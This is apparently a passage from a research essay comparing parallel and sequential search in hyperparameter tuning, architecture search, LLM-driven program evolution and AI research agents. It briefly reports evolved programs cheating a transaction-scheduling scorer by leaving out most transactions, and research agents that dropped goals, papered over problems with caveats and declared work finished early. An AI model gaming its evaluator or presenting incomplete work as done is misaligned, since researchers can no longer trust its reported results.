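These experiments date from 2012 to 2021, and most of the tuners had no knowledge of machine learning beyond the scores they received. Language models have such knowledge. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps on autoresearch, Andrej Karpathy's setup in which an AI agent improves the training code of a small language model.

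Each trial was a five-minute training run on one GPU. Every method got 24 hours of training time and three attempts. Some methods could change only 14 settings, while others could rewrite the training code. The score was the number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better.

| Method | What it could change | Average best score | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical tuner, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing 30% of trials | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 340 |
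| TPE, a classical tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 317 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 | 302 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 | 324 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 568 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 | 289 |
| Starting settings | – | 0.991 | – |

Random search fitted in so many trials because more than half of them ran out of memory and crashed within seconds. It completed about 250 trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. TPE improved on the starting score nearly four times as much, so most of its advantage came from learning which settings to try.

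Qwen, an open-weight model, did worse than random search when it could change only the 14 settings. It saw all earlier results but changed the settings in tiny steps and stayed close to their starting values.

The best method combined both kinds of learning. A classical tuner called CMA-ES proposed each trial, and a language model could review and replace the proposal on 30% of them. In one case, the tuner suggested a batch size of 61 and a form of attention that used a lot of memory. The language model changed these to 64 and a form that used less memory, and the trial set a new best score. When Qwen controlled 80% of the trials instead, the score was much worse, at 0.9902.

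The study covers one task and three attempts per method, so the difference between TPE and the Opus 4.6 agent is well within the noise. It also excludes the time the language models took to think. Later models may do better.

### Is research like tuning?

Some AI research is hyperparameter tuning. In METR's analysis of the NanoGPT speedrun, shallow and moderate changes, such as tuning settings, accounted for most of the speedup. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) treats automated machine learning research as a search through a large space of configurations, which would make it the same kind of problem as tuning, with many more options. The paper also acknowledges that agents that only adjusted numbers within a fixed architecture would offer little beyond classical tuners.

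But tuning makes parallel work look more effective than it would be in research where results suggest new options, because tuning's list of options is fixed. People also choose the ranges using lessons from earlier experiments, so some of the sequential learning has already happened when the search begins. That learning can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. When Bergstra and Bengio added the choice of how to process the data, which raised the number of settings from seven to nine, random search needed 32 trials instead of eight to beat the grids consistently, because many of the new options were harmful.

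The space of possible programs is far larger than the space of hyperparameter settings. When Ferreira and colleagues let a weak language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, edit the code freely, 87–94% of its trials failed. Random edits would presumably fail even more often, so each adaptive trial should replace many more random trials than it does in tuning.

Tuning also has a known score, which could bias the comparison in either direction. A tuner learns one number from each trial, while a researcher can read the logs and work out why a run failed. Each research result is therefore a better guide to what to try next, so waiting for results is more valuable in research than in tuning. But a researcher may not have a good measure of success, and waiting for a misleading result gains little.

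ASHA and population-based training also depend on early results predicting final ones. This often holds for tuning, but some reinforcement learning methods look worse with little compute and better with a lot. The speedups from these two tuning methods are therefore probably larger than those possible for research as a whole.

Finally, tuning trials take so little compute that a lab can run thousands of random ones instead of learning from earlier results. At five minutes each, the 15,512 random trials that matched the contest winner would take 32 GPUs about 40 hours. A lab could not do the same with three-month training runs, but it would have much more time to save. Skipping 15 rounds saves 75 minutes when a run takes five minutes, and almost four years when it takes three months. A lab with long runs would therefore accept a much worse trade of compute for time, but it could run far fewer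 of them in parallel.

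## What have very large parallel searches for architectures and algorithms found?

Since 2016, AI companies have run searches in which software proposes the design itself, not just the hyperparameters of a design people have already chosen. The software designed neural networks at first and later whole programs. The largest searches trained hundreds of networks at once and thousands in total, so they show what very large numbers of parallel experiments can achieve.

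### How neural architecture search works

A neural architecture search needs a set of possible designs (the search space), a method of proposing designs from it, and a way of scoring them. Scoring uses most of the compute because each design has to be trained first. Most searches therefore train small versions of the networks for a short time, then train only the best-scoring designs at full size.

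*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) used 800 GPUs to design networks for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs to classify. Another network, called the controller, wrote each design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer. A GPU trained the design, and the controller received the resulting accuracy as its reward. The search tried 12,800 designs, which took two weeks according to the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023).

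After Zoph and Le added more filters by hand, the best design had an error rate of 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a comparable hand-designed network and 3.46% for another. On a small language task, a similar search lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from the previous best of 66.0 to 62.4.

*Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) replaced the controller with evolution. The search began with a population of 100 random designs. At each step it drew 25 of them at random, copied the most accurate one, made one small random change to the copy and trained it. The new design then replaced the oldest one in the population.

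This search trained 20,000 small networks on 450 GPUs in about seven days. The team enlarged the best one and trained it on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, where it classified 82.8% of images correctly. The best design from an earlier controller-based search scored 82.7%, and the best hand-designed network in the comparison scored 81.5%.

### How close random search came

Both teams found that their methods beat random search, but they scored the random designs in the same compute-heavy way. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) paired random search with two scoring methods that use less compute. One was ASHA, the tuning method that stops weak trials early. The other was weight sharing, in which a single large network contains every design in the search space, so the search can score a design by switching on the relevant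 parts of that network instead of training the design from scratch.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. DARTS, a leading method at the time, also shares weights, and it uses gradients to learn which parts to keep.

| Method | GPU-days | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution (AmoebaNet-B) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| Controller (NASNet-A) | 2,000 | 2.65% |
| DARTS, rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 10 | 2.78% |
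| Random search with shared weights | 9.7 | 2.85% |
| Random search with early stopping | 9 | 3.03% |

Random search with shared weights came within 0.1 points of DARTS. The two compute-intensive searches did 0.2 to 0.3 points better, but they used 200 to 300 times the compute and different search spaces. On the language task, random search with shared weights beat DARTS in one run, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.9, and lost in another, with 56.5. In 2020, Kaicheng Yu and colleagues reported that leading search methods did about as well on average as picking designs at random from the same space.

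As in tuning, much of the learning had already happened before the search began. In the DARTS space, the best of 24 random designs had an error rate of 3.29%. The 2016 network, which came from years of human research and had about eight times as many weights, had an error rate of 3.46%, although newer training methods explain part of the difference. People had fixed the overall structure of the network in advance, and the search only decided how to wire up a small repeated block, using a short list of operations that already worked well.

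Random search does less well when people have done less to narrow the search space. In *Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?*, Bender, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared random search with an efficient method based on weight sharing, using progressively larger and harder search spaces. The efficient method had a substantial advantage on some large, realistic tasks.

Scores that take little compute can also mislead a search. Li and Talwalkar trained the designs from four DARTS runs, and the one that ranked first after 100 passes through the data ranked last after 600.

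### Searching for a better transformer

These searches usually targeted image classifiers, but Google also ran searches on the transformer. In 2019, David So, Chen Liang and Quoc Le published the Evolved Transformer, which they found with an evolutionary search whose starting population included the original transformer. It matched the translation quality of a large standard transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. Google used it in a chatbot called Meena in 2020, but most later language models kept a structure much closer to the original. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published changes to the transformer in the same code, including the Evolved Transformer, and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance.

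So and colleagues then searched over the lower-level operations that make up a transformer program. The result, *Primer* (2021), gets most of its gains from two changes. One squares the output of ReLU, a function that replaces negative signals with zero. The other adds a small convolution to the attention layers to mix each word's signals with those of its neighbors. So's team reported that a version with 500 million weights needed about a quarter of the training compute of a comparable standard model.

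Few people have adopted the convolution. Squared ReLU has been used more widely. It was part of the fifth record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and NVIDIA used it in its Nemotron-4 models. Most other large language models use SwiGLU, a gated function that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 without an automated search, although *Primer* found squared ReLU better than SwiGLU in its own tests. Two very large searches have thus produced one small lasting change, which competes with a hand-designed alternative.

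### Evolving whole programs

Later searches evolve computer programs instead of network diagrams. *FrugalEvo* (2026) describes the usual loop. The search keeps a database of programs and their scores. At each step, it selects a parent program and puts it in a prompt with a task description, some other programs from the database and summaries of earlier attempts. A language model writes a new version, and an automatic evaluator runs it and returns a score. The new program then joins the database, where it can become a parent.

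In 2020, Esteban Real and colleagues published AutoML-Zero, which built machine learning algorithms out of basic mathematical operations, starting from empty programs. It changed the programs at random, because language models could not yet propose changes. The search evolved small neural networks and the standard method of training them, and later versions added other known techniques, such as averaging the weights over time.

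Random search was impractical because the search space included so little human design. Real's team estimated that even for a trivial task, a good program could be as rare as one in a trillion. Evolution worked because the test tasks were small enough for each processor core to score thousands of programs a second. The evolutionary search mostly rediscovered methods people already knew.

FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in December 2023, used a language model to modify candidate programs. Its best-known result is a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. A cap set is a set of points on a grid with no three in a line. Each search used on the order of a million model-written programs, and only four of 140 searches found the 512-point set.

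DeepMind's AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, using stronger models and thousands of programs per search instead of millions. It found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best general method, which dated from 1969. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known result about 75% of the time and improved on it about 20% of the time. It also made an important piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.

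DeepMind tested which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered by removing them one at a time on two mathematical problems. Results got worse without evolution, without background information in the prompt, or with only a smaller model.

Such tests are rare elsewhere. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit by Yang and Shi of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking, none of which had been compared with a random search on the same budget.

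### Wide searches still proceed in generations

A design can't become a parent until it has a score, however many chips a search uses. The search by Real and colleagues trained 20,000 networks on 450 GPUs, or about 44 per GPU, so a line of descent could be only about 44 networks long, or somewhat longer if its members trained quickly. For Zoph and Le's image search, the figure is 16. Real and colleagues' evolutionary search would have taken more than eight years on a single GPU, so running it in parallel saved a great deal of time, but nobody measured how much better the slow version would have done.

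Real and colleagues' search, like an asynchronous tuner, started training a new network whenever a GPU was free. But with 450 networks in training and a population of 100, the population turned over more than four times while an average network trained, so the search chose each parent without the results of hundreds of networks still in training.

Random search has no such limit, which *Hierarchical Representations for Efficient Architecture Search* (2017) gives as its main advantage.

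AlphaEvolve's developers describe the same constraint. They could spend around 100 hours of computation scoring a single program, but warned that unless the work of scoring each program is split up and run in parallel, new generations appear more slowly and the search can make fewer changes in a row.

### Width against generations at equal compute

In a simple model, a search can test 10,000 candidates. Each candidate changes its parent's score by a random amount, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, and the best candidate becomes the next parent if it beats the current one. The table compares a case where half of all changes help with one where the average change lowers the score by three points, so only about one in 740 helps.

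| Candidates per generation | Generations | Total gain if half of changes help | Total gain if 1 in 740 helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 32 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 251 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,539 | 3.8 |

In the model, when half of the changes help, a thousand small generations gain about 400 times as much as a single huge one. When helpful changes are rare, ten generations of 1,000 candidates gain about three-quarters as much as a thousand generations of ten, in a hundredth of the time. Parallel search is therefore a good substitute for sequential search when most ideas fail, but a worse one as the proposer improves and more of its ideas work. The model assumes that improvements never run out, which exaggerates the value of many generations.

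There is little direct evidence from architecture search. Real and colleagues compared only five combinations of settings before their main experiment, with populations of 20, 64 and 100, and chose a population of 100.

Program search has better data. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three evolutionary methods on five tasks, with 40 independent searches of 200 steps each. From the logs, they calculated the best way to divide a smaller budget of about 800 programs among searches. On the three engineering tasks, six of the nine combinations of method and task did best with seven or fewer searches of more than 110 steps each.

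The other three did best with 13 to 36 shorter searches, but they are weak evidence for width. Two involved scheduling database transactions, and the best programs from those two methods cheated by leaving some transactions out. The third was on a task where neither more searches nor more steps made much difference.

Running many separate searches helps on some problems. The goal of the Heilbronn problem is to arrange points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. One method's expected score on it rose 19% with the best of 40 searches instead of a single search. On a circle-packing problem, the same method gained less than 1%.

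The widest search is a single generation, in which a model writes thousands of programs without seeing any results. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) tested this against the same three evolutionary methods. An independent program used about a sixth as many tokens as an evolved one, because an evolution prompt includes the program to be changed and some earlier attempts. With equal tokens, evolution was ahead by 5% or less on 12 of 15 combinations of task and method. It was 23–28% ahead on the other three, all of which were on the Heilbronn problem.

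Comparing by tokens mattered less than the title suggests. With equal numbers of programs, evolution's lead was already 6% or less on the same 12 combinations, once programs that cheated were excluded. The comparison may also understate evolution's advantage, because its scores were still rising when those of independent programs had nearly leveled off. In mathematics, even a 1% lead can be enough to set a new record.

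Wide sampling is much faster, though. If each step took five minutes, 200 steps would take about 17 hours, while independent programs could all run at once in five minutes. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) found a smaller difference in practice. It compared ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, with independent sampling and with a method that samples in a few rounds and shows the model some earlier programs. With $20 per problem for each method, the two simple methods took one to three hours and ShinkaEvolve took about ten.

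Of nine mathematical problems, independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The kissing problem asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In eleven dimensions, AlphaEvolve reached 593 and both sampling methods stopped at 438, though AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more hints from experts. Progress on this problem usually comes from extending a known arrangement, so a long chain of successive improvements helps.

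Gideoni and colleagues also found that the search space mattered more than the method, as it had for image classifiers. On one problem, AlphaEvolve and all three of their methods lowered a bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. After the team reformulated the problem by hand, its three methods all reached 0.3482, an improvement about twenty times as large.

Other results favor successive generations. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) evolved programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among its users. With 64 programs per search, evolution over 12 rounds kept improving, while repeatedly prompting the model gained little after the first few programs. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports that Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods did worse on the three kinds of problem it tested.

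The chains of useful steps may be shorter than the total number of steps suggests. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) examined 121 search logs and found that the final program was usually only a few changes away from the starting one. About 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines they had deleted earlier. On mathematical problems, taking one program from the middle of a search and tuning its numerical settings often did as well as completing the search. Some of the later steps therefore amounted to hyperparameter tuning, which runs well in parallel.

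The newest systems are designed to get more from each step. *TurboEvolve* (2026) asks the model for several different programs in one response and adjusts the number as it goes, which widens each generation without adding steps. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) starts with a cheap model and then passes the population to a stronger one. It had the highest average score in 11 of 12 combinations of task and budget. The handoff works only because each new program builds on programs from earlier steps.

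### Where width paid

Very wide searches have worked best where a computer can score each candidate quickly and exactly. A program can check exactly whether a set of points is a cap set, so FunSearch could run 140 searches and keep the four that succeeded, without the risk that they had passed by chance. AlphaEvolve, which found faster training code, could likewise time each version directly, without training a new Gemini model to see whether the change worked.

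When scores are noisy, testing more candidates in parallel helps less, because the top scorer may have been lucky. Gideoni and colleagues tested this on programs that combine several answers from a language model to solve math competition questions. Searches usually score such programs on about 100 questions. The selected programs lost more than 10% of their accuracy on new questions, and a simple majority vote among the model's answers beat all of them.

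Exact scores can also mislead if they measure the wrong thing, and wide searches are good at finding programs that exploit the mismatch. In the token comparison, one transaction scheduler scored five times as high as the best independent program by scheduling only three of 300 transactions. After Oved and colleagues excluded such programs, the lead fell to 2%.

When scoring a candidate means training a model, a search can test fewer candidates, and learning between rounds becomes more valuable. Gideoni and colleagues gave each method 24 hours and one GPU for each of ten machine learning competitions. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE, a system that improves its programs step by step, on only two competitions, while sampling in rounds did so on six. Each method had only one run per competition, so chance could have affected the results a lot, but independent sampling had done much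 better against ShinkaEvolve on the mathematical problems.

One of the clearer successes with trained models is Lion, an optimizer that Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google published in 2023. They found it by evolving short programs, scoring them on small proxy tasks and then testing the promising ones on larger tasks, because many that did well on small tasks did not do well on larger ones. Google has used Lion to train a model for its search advertising.

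Proxies make such searches possible. Real and colleagues ran a line of 44 generations in a week because each small network trained in about four hours. With three-day runs, the same line would take more than four months, and with three-month runs it would take 11 years, however many candidates each generation contained.

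## Do many AI agents at once get further than one agent working in sequence?

Architecture searches follow a fixed loop, but an AI research agent can read its logs, form a hypothesis and decide what to try next. A lab can run many agents separately and keep the best result, or have them share results as they go. It can compare either approach with a single agent that runs its experiments in order.

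The answer depends on what researchers hold equal. Sixteen GPUs should beat one over the same number of hours because they do more work. If the number of GPU-hours or experiments is the same, parallel agents have fewer chances to learn from earlier results, so a tie would mean that working in parallel didn't hurt their results.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

The simplest way to use many agents is best-of-k, which means making k separate attempts at a task and keeping the best. If the attempts are independent and their scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10 averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 averages 2.51, and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24.

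Suppose an agent's new training recipes save 5% of the compute on average, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The best of ten recipes would then save about 11%, the best of 100 about 15% and the best of 1,000 about 18%. All the recipes can be tested at once, so testing 1,000 takes no longer than testing one, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only about three points to the saving.

The lab also has to know which attempt is best. If its scores contain random errors as large as the real differences between attempts, the one it picks out of 100 will average only 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. With perfect scores, 16 attempts would do as well.

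In 2024, OpenAI researchers tested AI agents on MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Their best agent, built on the model o1-preview, earned a medal in 16.9% of the competitions with one attempt at each and in 34.1% with eight. If every attempt at every competition had had a 16.9% chance of earning a medal, eight attempts would have earned one in 77% of the competitions. The agent could evidently earn medals fairly often in some competitions and hardly ever in others, so repetition helped only with those in between. The 34.1% figure is also generous, because OpenAI counted a competition as a success if any of the eight attempts earned a medal, without requiring the agent to pick which one to submit.

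OpenAI also tried longer runs. An agent built on an older model, GPT-4o, won medals in 8.7% of the competitions when it had 24 hours and in 11.8% when it had 100. With six separate 24-hour attempts, it did about as well as o1-preview did with one. The six attempts therefore helped more than the single 100-hour run, though they used about 1.4 times as much GPU time.

RE-Bench, which METR published the same year, compared agents with human experts on seven AI research tasks. To fill a long time budget, METR ran an agent many times and kept the best score, splitting 32 hours into as many as 64 half-hour attempts. The best agents scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents when both had 32. An agent started from scratch in each half-hour attempt, while an expert could spend hours improving one solution.

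OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' single-attempt success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Four independent attempts, each with a 46% chance, would succeed at least once 91% of the time. But the 46% is an average over very different tasks, and more attempts would help little on any that agents almost always fail. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 35% of those that involved launching them.

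Repeated attempts can also protect against runs that break. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning AI papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code and asked agents to find their own. A GPT-5 agent made three attempts at each task. Its attempts averaged 39% of the original paper's result, while the best attempt at each task averaged 76%.

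One task was to teach a model new categories without making it forget old ones. The best of three attempts reached 80.4% accuracy, and the average was 30.8%, so the other two must have averaged about 6%. The best attempt was still less accurate than a method in the starting code, which reached 86.8%. Only one of the 15 attempts on the five tasks beat the methods the agent had started with.

### Sixteen GPUs for one agent

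Karpathy's autoresearch, which Ferreira and colleagues used in their tuning experiments, normally gives one agent one GPU, and the agent keeps a change only if it helps. In Karpathy's first overnight run, the agent found about 20 improvements that together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%. The agent spends most of its time waiting, because each training run takes five minutes and editing the code and reading the results takes about a minute.

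SkyPilot, which makes open-source software for running jobs on many machines, gave one Claude Code agent 16 GPUs for the same task. In about eight hours, the agent submitted about 910 experiments, about 700 of which gave valid results, and lowered the score from 1.003 to 0.974 bits per byte. SkyPilot reports that an agent with one GPU would have needed about 72 hours, nine times as long.

But SkyPilot simulated the single-GPU agent instead of running it. At ten experiments an hour, that agent would run about 720 in 72 hours, close to the number of valid results from the parallel run. The ninefold speedup therefore seems to be just the ratio of the parallel run's 90 experiments an hour to the single agent's ten. That speedup is right only if an agent that saw each result before choosing the next experiment would need as many experiments as one that chose 10 to 13 at a time.

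The parallel run also used more compute, 128 GPU-hours compared with 72. Sixteen GPUs with an agent each could have completed about 160 experiments an hour, and SkyPilot's agent ran experiments at about 56% of that rate. SkyPilot has an interest in the result because the post promotes its tool.

Another test gives a rough check on the speedup. In *AUTOSCIENTISTS* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), one agent running autoresearch lowered the score from 0.998 to about 0.978 in 65 experiments. SkyPilot's agent started from 1.003 and needed about 420 experiments to reach 0.977. At SkyPilot's rates, 65 experiments would take one GPU about six and a half hours, and 420 would take the 16 GPUs four to five hours. This comparison puts the speedup closer to 1.5 times than to nine times, though the tests had different starting points and possibly different models.

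SkyPilot argues that parallel runs made the agent's search better as well as faster. The agent tested six model widths in one round, saw the trend and chose the best. An agent testing one width at a time might have tried a slightly larger model, seen no gain and moved on. SkyPilot calls the change in width the biggest single jump. But by its own figures, the phase that found the better width accounts for 0.004 of the total improvement of 0.029, while the first 200 or so experiments, mostly hyperparameter tuning, account for 0.022.

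The search still went through five phases, each building on the one before, though the agent had not planned them. For example, the agent could not tune the wider model's settings until it knew that a wider model was better.

Some of the late progress may have come from hardware. Thirteen of the GPUs were H100s and three were faster H200s, which fit more training into five minutes, so identical settings scored about 0.005 better on an H200. The agent noticed this and began to screen ideas on the H100s and confirm the best ones on the H200s. But the search improved the score by only 0.003 after its first 420 experiments, which is less than the difference in score between the two chips.

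The agent's reasoning cost about $9, while the GPUs cost roughly $260. At those prices, a lab could add many more agents before the agents' reasoning cost as much as the experiments.

### Fewer experiments for the same result

AutoScientists, the system Gao and colleagues tested, puts nine agents on one problem. Three study the results and propose experiments, which the other six run. No central planner assigns the work. The agents post proposals on a shared forum, criticize one another's ideas before using any GPU time, and keep lists of dead ends. When a team's recent experiments haven't brought any improvement, the agents can regroup around other ideas.

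AutoScientists reached a score of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while the single agent needed 65. Gao and colleagues counted experiments rather than hours, so this result reflects how well each system chose experiments, not how quickly it ran them. Both systems had the same compute for experiments, but the nine agents in AutoScientists used more language-model tokens.

In a second test, both systems started from the recipe that AutoScientists had reached after 50 experiments, which scored 0.9777, and both received the list of dead ends. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments and lowered the score to 0.9730, while the single agent found none in 100. One of the seven only corrected for noise in the starting score. Another changed the order of normalization inside attention, which the single agent never proposed because it kept adjusting settings that were already near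 their best values.

Using several agents can help even when the experiments run one at a time. On 24 biomedical machine learning tasks, each system had only one GPU, so its training runs ran in sequence. The multi-agent system, AutoScientists, ranked at the 74th percentile of human entries on average, and the single agent ranked at the 66th. The standard errors are 6 to 7 points, so the difference could be partly chance.

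More GPUs sped up the work, but less than proportionally. The time per experiment fell by a factor of 1.52 with two GPUs and 2.18 with four, because the agents' reasoning took as long as before. Under Amdahl's law, these figures imply that about 30% of the time with one GPU was spent on work that extra GPUs could not speed up. If that share stayed the same, even unlimited GPUs would make AutoScientists only a little over three times as fast on these five-minute experiments.

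The gains also depended on the agents reacting to results. When they formed teams at the start and could not change them later, their best score was 0.9806 instead of 0.9777 (lower is better), and it was worse still when they could not communicate.

### Workers that build on one another's results

The clearest comparison of one worker with many comes from Meta's *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which used 30 of the MLE-bench competitions. Each worker was an AI agent with its own GPU, and a central program stored every solution and its score. Whenever a worker finished, the program gave it one earlier solution to improve or two to combine, without waiting for the other workers. The table shows the average percentile the system would have reached among human competitors.

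| Setup, all using Gemini 3.0 Pro | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One worker | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four workers sharing solutions | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| Eight workers sharing solutions | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight workers making separate attempts | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Eight workers sharing solutions but scoring their own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

In the same number of hours, eight workers did far better than one, but they used eight times the compute. With GPU-hours held equal, eight workers scored 59.9 after three hours and one worker scored 56.8 after 24, a difference smaller than the standard error of either score. Hambardzumyan and colleagues report that the gap at equal compute grew to 5.2 points at 96 GPU-hours and 7.5 at 144. So on these tasks, shorter chains of experiments did no visible harm and may have helped. The explanation in *AIRA2* is that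 a lone worker gets stuck improving one kind of solution, while several workers try different ones.

Extra workers mostly saved time when they didn't share solutions. Eight workers that each started from scratch improved quickly, then leveled off at 65.2, close to the 63.5 that one worker reached in 72 hours. From 24 to 72 hours they gained 1.2 points, while eight workers that shared solutions gained 4.2. Going from four to eight sharing workers made almost no difference after the first few hours.

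Reliable scoring mattered as much as the number of GPUs. In the last row, the workers chose their own test data and reported their own scores, as agents did in earlier systems. In the other rows, the central program scored every solution on the same hidden data. After 24 hours, eight workers reporting their own scores had done no better than one worker scored by the central program, and they did not improve after that.

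Hambardzumyan and colleagues also fitted a formula to these results. The expected percentile for N workers and t hours is P = 100g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 × log₁₀(2.631t + 1) × log₁₀(4.854N + 1). The table shows the formula's predictions for different ways of using 72 GPU-hours.

| Workers | Hours | Predicted percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 63 |
| 4 | 18 | 68 |
| 8 | 9 | 68 |
| 24 | 3 | 66 |
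| 72 | 1 | 58 |

By this formula, a moderate number of workers is best, and 24 workers would take a third as long as eight and score about three points lower. But the experiments used at most eight workers, so the last two rows are extrapolations. The formula also assumes that with enough workers the score approaches 100 in any amount of time, however short. This excludes any limit from sequential steps, so the formula can't show whether one exists.

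Using a better model helped about as much as running eight times as long. With eight workers, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 71.7 in three hours, while Gemini 3.0 Pro needed 24 hours to reach 71.8.

### The same number of experiments in a different order

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six search strategies on 18 machine learning research tasks. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and each had three runs per task with 100 experiments per run. The number of tokens was not equal across strategies. The score is the improvement over the starting method, as a share of the range between the worst and best possible results.

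| Strategy | How it searches | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search that extends the most promising results | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | One change at a time, kept only if it helps | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Alternates between improving the best solution and fixing failed ones | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolves a population of programs | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists ideas at the start, then works on each separately | 0.132 |
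| AIRA | Tree search that balances new and proven branches | 0.132 |

The AI Scientist v1 is the closest to a fully parallel strategy, because none of its ideas depends on the others' results. It achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that autoresearch did with its single chain, and it used the most tokens. A lab could run the AI Scientist's ideas in parallel and finish much sooner, though in this test all six strategies took about 30 hours. Keeping ideas separate doesn't fully explain its low score, since AIRA learns from earlier results and did no better.

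The best time to switch from working in sequence to branching out may depend on the task. Autoresearch ranked first on tasks where small changes often helped and sixth where they rarely did. This fits the simple model of evolutionary search, in which long chains gain the most when many changes help. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts like autoresearch and branches out from several of its best solutions once it stops improving. It averaged 0.208, ahead of all six agents they had compared.

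A newer version of the AI Scientist also combines parallel and sequential work. Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Scientist*, complain that autonomous research agents tend toward "myopic hill-climbing". Their system runs several workers in parallel, each following its own sequence of research cycles from its own best program. At the end of a cycle, a worker publishes its conclusions, and the others read them before starting their next cycle. The workers can therefore run long experiments without interruption, but they learn of each other's results with a delay of up to one cycle.

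### When parallel work makes agents worse

Garikaparthi and colleagues gave their GPT-5 agent a tool for launching several training runs at once and checking on them later. With the tool, the agent's average score fell from 39% to 13% of the original papers' results, and the share of subtasks it completed fell from 26.5% to 11.2%. On one task, the agent launched three runs, saw empty logs, concluded that the runs had failed and canceled them all after 52 minutes. On another, it saw an error message but kept checking the run without investigating the error.

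Each of these runs had a single GPU, so launching several jobs added no hardware. The sequential scores also varied widely from run to run, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The failures were mistakes in managing jobs, and later agents may make fewer of them. SkyPilot's agent kept 16 machines supplied with work, though each of its experiments lasted only five minutes. Garikaparthi and colleagues also gave the best run on each task another 12 hours of sequential work and $10 of model use, but most made no further progress.

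Some tasks don't divide well even when agents manage the work competently. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 180 combinations of model, team and task, all with the same tools and token budgets. On financial analysis, where several agents can research different parts of a question at once, a team with a coordinator did 80.9% better than one agent. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step changes which materials are left for the next, every kind of team did 39–70% worse.

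With a fixed token budget, messages between agents leave fewer tokens for the problem itself. Adding agents also brought little benefit once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. None of the four benchmarks involved machine learning research, where waiting for training runs would make working in sequence even slower.

Agents working on mathematics don't have to wait for a model to train. OpenAI has reported using about 10,000 agents in the run behind its claimed result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A proof can still have a long chain of steps, but mathematicians can assume that an unproved step is true and work on what follows from it while others try to prove it. A wrong guess wastes only reasoning. In machine learning, researchers can't study a model that they haven't trained yet. So even if OpenAI's result is correct, a swarm's success in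 mathematics is weak evidence of how well one would do when its experiments take weeks.

### Agents that do not use the time they have

Sequential work has an advantage only if the agent changes its plans when results come in. A team led by Princeton researchers tested this in "shadow evaluations", in which AI agents were given the central questions of two unpublished papers and the researchers who wrote those papers reviewed the agents' work. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPU credits and web access. The reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

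The agents ran hundreds of experiments in six days, which is long enough for many rounds of short ones. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an account by members of the team, reports that both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. After quick tests on poor or synthetic data, they dropped directions that the reviewers found impressive, so these proxy experiments steered the research the wrong way. When their own automated reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. Neither agent spent even half of its budget for model use, and one declared the project finished seven hours early.

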